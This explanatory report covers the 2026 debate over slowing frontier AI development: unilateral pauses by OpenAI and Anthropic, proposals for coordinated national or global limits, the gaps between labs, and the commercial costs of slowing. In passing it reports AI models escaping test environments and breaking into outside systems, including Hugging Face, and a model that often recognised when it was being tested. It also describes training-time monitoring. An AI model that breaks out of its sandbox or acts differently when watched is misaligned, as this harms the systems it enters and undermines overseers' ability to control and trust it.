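# Slowing one AI lab or limiting them all: unilateral slowdowns, government-imposed global limits and their effects on competition

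## The companies, the technology and the events behind the debate

Slowing AI development means limiting how fast companies build more capable models, usually to give safety research and laws time to catch up. A company can slow its own work, whatever its rivals do. Governments can also slow every company at once, through a restriction that covers all the countries where the most advanced models are developed. Both ideas were marginal for years but moved to the centre of the AI debate during 2026, when the heads of the leading American companies began to ask publicly for a slower pace. Who would lose from either kind of slowdown, and how much, depends on how those companies work and how close they are to each other in AI development.

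### Frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. In the United States the main ones are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. The strongest Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. All of them depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. A lab can use the same chips for research experiments, training runs or serving paying customers, so slowing one activity frees compute for another.

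The leading AI labs are large businesses. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the largest stock market debut in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its own listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had too much safety work to do, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Competition between the labs is partly responsible for the recent leaps in AI's abilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Lab executives are interested parties when they describe the dangers of AI or how close their rivals are.

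### From pretraining to release

A new model begins with pretraining. Developers feed a neural network a huge amount of text and other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, until the network predicts the data well. This is the longest and most expensive stage, and it gives the model its basic abilities.

Later training turns the model into something people can use. Developers train it on worked examples, on ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems. They also shape which instructions it follows, what it refuses and how it behaves when it works alone for hours. Much of the work on alignment (getting a model to act as its developers and users intend) happens at this stage, as does much of the testing, though labs also test at other points.

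Once a lab has a working model, it can use it internally before anyone outside sees it. Staff use it to write code, run experiments, produce training data and grade the output of other models. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. Some models are never released. In December 2024 Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house to improve a smaller and cheaper one. Other outlets had reported that Anthropic's large model was late and that big training runs across the industry were disappointing, so the reason Anthropic held it back is disputed. Still, a lab has little commercial reason to sell a large model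 if it can transfer most of that model's ability to a smaller one.

Public release is the last stage. Most American labs keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Developers cannot recall these models once they are published.

A lab can slow any of these stages and leave the others running. Postponing pretraining delays the next generation of models, but the lab still sells the current one and can improve it with further training. When Anthropic postponed a pretraining run in November 2026, it continued smaller-scale research, which UA.News reports will make up some of the lost time. OpenAI said it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A lab can also finish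 a model and spend longer on testing and alignment before anyone uses it.

A company that holds back a release loses sales immediately, but this does little by itself to slow the growth of capabilities, because staff can use the unreleased model to build its successor. It also leaves the company with much stronger AI than the public has. Fist and Khan count that gap among the risks, since one firm could gain a large advantage in hacking, persuasion or economic power. If the company restricts internal use instead, customers keep their current product, and the next model takes longer to build.

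Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in a June 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026) that anyone who wanted to slow the frontier should bar the leading lab from using its top model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard does not favour slowing down; he was accusing Anthropic of doing the reverse of what its own worries implied. His claim that the frontier would then stand still "by definition" goes too far, since a second-placed lab could use the best model to move ahead. But he was right that slowing the frontier depends on restricting the leading lab's use of its top model for research. A lab's announcement that it is "slowing down" is therefore of little use unless the lab specifies which stage of development it will slow.

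### Recursive self-improvement

Internal use attracts so much attention because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, in its full form without any human involvement. Progress is expected to speed up because each model takes over some of the work of building the next, such as writing the code for an experiment or finding out why a training run failed. The next model should then arrive sooner and be better at that work, so it takes over more, and the one after it arrives sooner still. Copies of a model are limited only by compute, while human researchers need sleep and labs can hire only so many of them.

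AI already does part of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), summarised by Fortune (2026), reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These are the company's figures about its own product, and code is only an input to AI progress, so eight times as much code may not even double the rate of progress.

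Task length is a more telling measure because it tracks how long a model can work before someone has to step in. The blogger yohasebe (2026), in *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites Anthropic's statement that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. Fist and Khan cite an older estimate of seven months, from January 2026. Over a year, doubling every four months multiplies task length by eight, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by a little over three.

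Building a model takes more than engineering, however. Fist and Khan distinguish coding from what researchers call taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running. Anthropic named taste as one of the things AI was still worst at, but there are signs that it is improving. In one Anthropic project, models had to propose and test ideas on an open problem in AI safety over five to seven days. They achieved a 97% improvement in performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The comparison covers only one problem and two people, and success on that problem may not carry over to choosing the direction of a whole research programme. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a simple forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

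Several constraints could limit how much all this speeds up progress. Experiments need compute, so a lab with a million tireless researchers could still be held back by a shortage of chips. Each further gain may also take more research effort than the last. Data may run short, and skill in fields with checkable answers, like mathematics, may not transfer to messier work. Fist and Khan raise all of these points and conclude that growth could continue at its current rate, though they think a sharp acceleration becomes more likely as automation nears completion.

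Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Fist and Khan found the public evidence mixed as of August. Anthropic's documentation for its recent models suggested a steeper trend, while an independent index of capabilities showed no recent speed-up. Such an index would lag behind changes inside the labs, because labs use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them.

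Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that Amodei said on 30 November that current systems cannot yet build their successors independently, though he expects that they may soon. The worry in the meantime is that if development speeds up and the study of how models behave does not, people will understand each new generation less well than the one before and have less time to fix the problems they find. In this debate, "pacing" means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A "pause" is a temporary stop to training more capable models.

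### How far apart the labs are

A lab's lead is the time a follower would need to reach the lab's present capability. Slowing down shrinks that lead, and if the slowdown lasts longer than the lead, another lab moves ahead. This is why so much of the debate is about how many months ahead the leading lab is.

Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, the leading US companies are only a few months apart and American models are usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He gave these figures while describing his own company's delay as a substantial concession. A company gives up more by delaying when its lead is small, so outside estimates of these gaps are useful.

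Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests in April 2026 and placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Amodei's range fits both estimates, though the gap has at times been narrower than his lower figure.

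The gap between US and Chinese models also changes over time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on one widely used index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. Four American companies overtook it within about two months, which roughly supports Amodei's other figure of a few months between US labs, although precise measurements of that gap are scarcer.

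By late autumn the Chinese labs seemed to be falling further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison that puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could grow to nine months. It attributes this to tighter American controls on advanced chips and new defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. On the index it uses, the best public American model scores 65 and the best Chinese one 47, but the index's method had just changed, and points don't convert precisely into months. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the gap at the end of 2026.

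Open-weight models are worth measuring separately because anyone can run them. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. This doesn't conflict with the seven-month figure for China, because the four-month average covers a shorter and more recent period.

All of these numbers compare models that people outside the labs can test, and a lab in either country may be using models internally that are months more advanced. The numbers also reflect how long catching up took when the leader's products were on sale, so that rivals could study them and, US security agencies say, distil them, though several Chinese labs deny relying on distillation. Following is easier than going first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei allows,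 since a Chinese lab that drew level would still have to push the frontier forward itself. The measured gap also has less effect on the debate in Washington than one might expect. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people kept describing China as about to catch up.

### The order of events

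Calls for a slowdown used to come mostly from academics and critics of the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes how, by the summer of 2026, founders and senior scientists at the labs had taken up the cause. The dates that matter for what follows are these:

- March 2023: an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calls for a pause in training the most powerful models.
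- 4 June 2026: Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* and asks for the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models had escaped a closed environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broken into other companies' systems.
- Late July 2026: more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies sign *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking Washington to back an international effort to control the pace.
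- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorse its direction the same day.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation and reports Anthropic's own first steps; within hours OpenAI publishes *People must remain in control of the future*.

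## What separates slowing oneself from asking for limits on everyone

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, for use "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Other headlines included 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. On 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to three chief executives asking them to pause their companies' work. The Washington Examiner reported this as a call for a nationwide pause in *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026).

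A person can support slowing down now, asking others to slow down now, or asking for the means to slow down later without supporting the other two. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi writes that until OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he opposed forcing labs to slow down, but wanted them to voluntarily move resources into safety work and wanted governments to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

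### Five questions to ask of any proposal

Most proposals can be told apart by whom they bind, who enforces them, whether the duty depends on what others do, what they limit, and when they start.

A "unilateral slowdown" usually means that a single lab limits its own development whatever its rivals do, but the term can also describe a country acting alone. A law that slowed every American lab would stop them from overtaking one another, yet the United States would still be slowing unilaterally with respect to China. The Indian Express reports Amodei's view that US companies should not slow down unilaterally if Chinese labs are free to keep advancing. That is mainly an argument about countries, and it does not settle whether Anthropic should slow while OpenAI carries on.

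Enforcement is different from verification, which means confirming that another party is keeping to a limit. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, with desks, access badges and company laptops. They would have a good chance of noticing a broken promise and could report it, but they could not make the lab stop.

A lab may promise to stop if its rivals do, or to stop if its own models become too dangerous. Both commitments are conditional, but only the first lapses when a rival refuses to slow.

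The main candidates for a limit are compute, capability, the rate of progress and release. Compute is the easiest to count, but it becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as developers learn to get more out of the same chips. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a model may not pass until stated safeguards are in place. It is closer to the danger itself, but it needs reliable tests. A limit on the rate of progress needs an agreed measure of speed, which nobody has. Outsiders can easily check a limit on release, but it does not restrict internal use.

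A limit can start today, on a set date, or when a model reaches a threshold. If it starts at a threshold, someone has to judge when a model has reached it.

### Five forms of slowdown

Put to the proposals of recent years, these questions produce five basic forms.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Does it depend on others? | What it limits | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral slowdown | One lab | The lab itself | No | Whatever the lab chooses | When the lab chooses |
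| Conditional commitment | One lab | The lab itself | Only if the named conditions concern rivals | Whatever the lab promised | When the named conditions hold |
| Agreement between labs | The labs that sign | The signatories, perhaps with outside evaluators | Yes, on the other signatories | Whatever the terms cover | When the terms provide |
| National law | Every lab under one government | Regulators and courts | Not on rivals' consent | Whatever the law defines | When the law takes effect |
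| Global limit | Labs in every country near the frontier | Each government at home, with checks on the others | Yes, on other governments | Something that governments can verify abroad | When enough governments agree |

Slowdowns under an agreement, a law or a global limit are all coordinated, because the labs slow together. Many people support several forms at once. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He treats slowing alone as a stopgap, hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the labs have shared safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). OpenAI had already slowed on its own, pausing parts of its frontier-model development after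 the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Pacing and pausing

People who want to slow AI also disagree about whether to pause the work or pace it, letting it continue at a lower rate. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Pausing and pacing can overlap, since a lab that halts training for a few weeks whenever its safety work falls behind also slows its progress over the year.

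A harder problem is choosing the baseline against which to measure a slowdown. Amodei wrote that labs must improve their models more slowly, though progress would still seem fast. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has a different baseline in mind. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a comment in which Ball describes a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

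That only makes sense to someone who expects AI to speed up enormously. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi also quotes, expects that once AI systems do all of the research, a jump as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 will happen at least every 24 hours. Such a jump now takes three to six months. A rule that allowed one jump a month would make progress about thirty times slower than Hammond forecasts, but still three to six times faster than it is now. Many opponents of slowing down want better chatbots and new medicines, and they would get them under that rule. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will advance if nobody intervenes.

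### Requests to the labs

The signatories of an open letter, a US senator and a group of state lawmakers have all asked the labs themselves to slow down, but each saw a different role for government. The open letter came first. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

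That campaign asked all the labs to pause together, rather than one to stop while the rest continued. The institute argued in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a public commitment by all the labs would relieve the competitive pressure on each of them. It suggested that the pause might apply only to training runs above some compute threshold, because total computation was a good proxy for how powerful a model was. Other AI research could continue. The institute also said six months was too short for other countries to catch up. But Chinese labs are now about six to nine months behind, so a six-month American pause would use up most or all of the lead.

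Amodei thinks the idea made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But the signatories also wanted the time for other work, including shared safety protocols and independent audits. His objection is weaker against those, since outside evaluators are the first thing he asked for in 2026. The signatories also pointed out that OpenAI itself had foreseen a time when the most advanced labs should agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, which would have been pacing, though the word only caught on three years later.

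Sanders (2026) addressed only Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, not Google or Musk's company. He told them to pause AI development and warned that if they did not act, he and his Senate colleagues would. He did not make any company's pause depend on the others pausing, so he was in effect asking for three unilateral pauses and threatening a law.

His best argument was that the companies had already promised to stop. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its scaling outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta said it would stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that it could not mitigate, and OpenAI said it would halt at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place. All of these conditions concern a lab's own models, so a rival's refusal to slow down does not release the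 lab from its promise.

Sanders declared that AI had reached the critical threshold, but he did not compare any model with the definitions in the companies' policies. He did not need to for OpenAI's Astra model because, according to thezvi, OpenAI had itself invoked its critical threshold for Astra days earlier. It had locked the model down and taken extra precautions, thezvi reports, but still intended to release it soon. OpenAI released Astra in early September. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether those precautions amounted to strong safeguards, which OpenAI judged for itself.

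On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders' office announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would pause advanced AI development nationwide until a federal regulator had set safety rules, a pause the Washington Examiner had reported in August. It would also ban superintelligence permanently and direct the United States to seek international agreements against building it anywhere, so it combines a national law with an attempt at a global limit.

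On the same day, five state lawmakers who had led the passage of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked for an agreement among labs instead of a law. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", with terms that the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see the framework as a replacement for action by states, Congress or other countries. They did not specify what the labs should limit, what would happen to a lab that broke the terms or how antitrust law would treat such a deal.

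### A prohibition without an enforcer

In October 2025 a much broader coalition called for a stronger measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep the prohibition in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The prohibition would limit capability, so labs could go on building weaker systems.

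Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said in the institute's press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). This understates what he signed, because the statement also requires public support. A system that every scientist considered safe would remain illegal if the public did not want it.

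The boundary of the prohibition is also uncertain. The introduction to the statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while Hardin defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but was poor at judging people might be prohibited under Hardin's definition but not under the introduction's.

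The signatories also named no enforcer or procedure. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, Ball and others objected to this at the time, and the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of a petition, but two governments could both support the statement and still disagree about who should inspect whose data centres.

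### A request for tools

In July 2026, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They feared that automated research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Their request rested on the premises that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the frontier as a whole.

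akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories on the day of publication. It held 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison later gave a total of 1,324. Nearly half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic, which is much smaller than OpenAI. By a count in thezvi that used staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Support was stronger near the top. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

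Signing the letter did not commit a signatory's employer. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies, though OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". But on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

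The letter's careful wording helped it attract so many signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the race for superintelligence, called "pace" a weasel word and would have preferred "the option to stop". thezvi agreed with Soares's version but thought that "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. That was probably right, but the wording also let people who want quite different rates of progress sign the same sentence. Two weeks later, Sanders described the letter as a call for "a pause button" and demanded that the companies pause at once.

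### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay contains a unilateral commitment, a plan for coordination among democracies and a plan for the whole world, so a one-line summary will almost certainly mislead. The first step is for every frontier lab to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, starting with narrow agreements. Amodei doesn't insist on this order, and he thinks a full global pause is unlikely.

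Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever other labs did. This was unilateral but not a slowdown, because an evaluator watching a training run does not slow it down. Anthropic announced only in November that it was postponing a run.

The other chief executives who welcomed the essay supported different measures. Altman said OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk endorsed pacing but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Limiting release in this way would not restrict recursive self-improvement. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Amadori had argued in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI globally, and that restricting deployment is not enough.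 If the danger comes from AI systems building their successors inside the labs, Amadori is right that limits must apply to development.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Musk signed a White House accord with President Trump. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. Though they signed together, each company remains responsible for its own technology, and none of these promises limits compute, capability, development speed or release.

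### Which disputes remain

Some objections to the July letter address a proposal it did not make. The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" That is a serious objection to an American slowdown, but the signatories had asked for an international effort, partly because they shared his worry. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote that the labs "could just stop". They could, but one lab stopping would not give governments any means of limiting the rest. The Next Web, which quotes both men, treats Sinofsky's remark as a charge of bad faith. It can also be read as a question about why the labs don't slow themselves while they wait for governments, and distinguishing a unilateral slowdown from global limits does not answer that question.

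Signatories and their sympathisers disagree about whether stopping alone makes sense. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that labs must coordinate because no one is willing to stop alone. On this view they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by carrying on whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all stopped. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies this. In a comment quoted by thezvi, he argues that the situation is now so dangerous that capabilities research at a frontier lab is irrational even for someone acting alone, and that if one lab stopped, others could stop more easily. He accepts that this depends on how great the danger is. In August thezvi was not yet persuaded, though he was less sure than two weeks before.

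People also disagree about who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly under the guidance of the company that is winning. Amodei also wants legislation, but he argues that laws take time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime, which is close to what the state lawmakers asked for. The remaining disagreement is over the months or years before any law takes effect, when only the people who run the labs can slow them.

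## What a lab gives up when it slows alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Both companies describe these steps as costly. A larger sacrifice makes them look better, so their descriptions are worth checking against what stopped, for how long, and what each company kept selling.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* made the first pause public on 18 August 2026, four weeks after the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In RL, which is part of later training, a model attempts tasks and an automatic score rewards its successes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before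 paused any development over safety. Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended, while smaller runs and tests went ahead, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After the break-in, the company had also stopped its frontier models from doing any research job in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and it then checked each job before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it would end, according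 to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*.

Some of the loss will last. OpenAI now runs software that monitors what its models do during training and testing, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes. The company estimates that this adds 20% to the compute used by the monitored work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI can therefore do about a sixth less of that work than before.

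Customers barely noticed the first pause. According to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Astra went on sale in early September. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says the hold on the biggest training run was for a few weeks. She adds that Astra's testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. About half the time, the model had recognised that it was being tested.

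The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and said it would resume training only after adding safeguards, according to BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026). SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of The Verge's coverage, dates the halt to 20 September and links it to a model that had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI also stopped letting its top models use tools, according to the summary.

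OpenAI said the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It is hard to say how long the pause lasted because the company set a condition for restarting, not a date. The pause did not keep new products off the market for long, since OpenAI had released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December. In *AI #197*, thezvi found the model more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. OpenAI may have done much of the model's training before the halt, in which case the delay will affect the next release instead.

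### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In August, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it could continue work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed one stage of development by at least six weeks.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of what changed. Amodei said that Anthropic had raised the standard it required before training its next generation of models, and that no security incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams working on RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models). More than 100 others, including some senior technical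 leaders, are now following them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, so this second group is about 2% of the company, though it must be a larger share of the people who can build a frontier model.

The company has built isolated computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make their weights harder to steal. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own. If Amodei is not satisfied with progress on security by January, he will extend the delay, UA.News reports. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and he expects it to recover some of the lost time but by no means all.

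Anthropic also kept selling new models, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. It is holding some newer models back from general release until it has better filters against misuse, which probably costs it more sales this winter than the pretraining delay does. It also held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

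According to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment and security is exempt, and the rule does not stop staff from continuing capabilities research with older models. Amodei wants a law requiring every lab to wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic is not adopting the longer period alone.

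### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, a month before Amodei's essay, Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. An S-1 is the document in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the American public. NDTV covered the delay under the headline *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, but Anthropic had postponed the start of a training run, not interrupted one.

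The October and November accounts almost certainly describe the same delay, since the stage, type of model and approximate length all match. In the filing, Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, while in November Amodei also cited alignment. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to its business in the filing, and Amodei presented it in the essay as a first step towards rules he wants for the whole industry.

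If it is the same delay, Anthropic had decided on it before November, when pretraining was due to begin. It had time to find other work for the staff and chips, so the delay would have wasted less of their time than a sudden stop. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, as the blog Tech Trenches complains. The otherwise scathing blog still accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

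The filing also disclosed pauses that followed an incident. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, a mistake left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models got into real computer systems. Anthropic then suspended some tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier RL environments. Amodei's statement that no incident was involved applies only to the pretraining delay.

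Anthropic gave investors little reason to expect it to slow down alone. In thezvi's reading of the S-1, the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but regards the rest of pacing as something the whole industry must do together. Its core plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building AI, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. thezvi is a critic who summarises bluntly, and companies use the risk section of an S-1 to list nearly everything that could go wrong. But Anthropic has now told its shareholders that its future depends on the process Amodei wants to slow down, which will make a long slowdown difficult to justify to them unless its rivals slow down too.

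### Sales, investors, staff and idle chips

A late release costs a lab money if customers would have paid more for the new model, or if they leave for a better one in the meantime. Customers seem to respond quickly to quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which thezvi considers poor by the company's standards. He partly blames models that users disliked and the strength of Astra. If a delay pushed Anthropic's whole revenue curve back by six weeks at that rate of growth, its revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. The real loss should be much smaller, because the company can keep improving and selling its current models while one pretraining run is late.

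OpenAI's experience supports this. It gained ground on Anthropic in the quarter when it paused training, because Astra was nearly ready and the pause mostly affected later models. A lab that pauses briefly just before a major release may lose few sales that year, but it could lose many more if it pauses a few months earlier, when it has nothing new to sell.

Investors could also punish a lab for slowing down. A lab that depends on outside money to buy compute has to consider how its results compare with its rivals'. OpenAI paused when some of its shareholders were already disappointed, 刘 reports. Its revenue had grown by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter.

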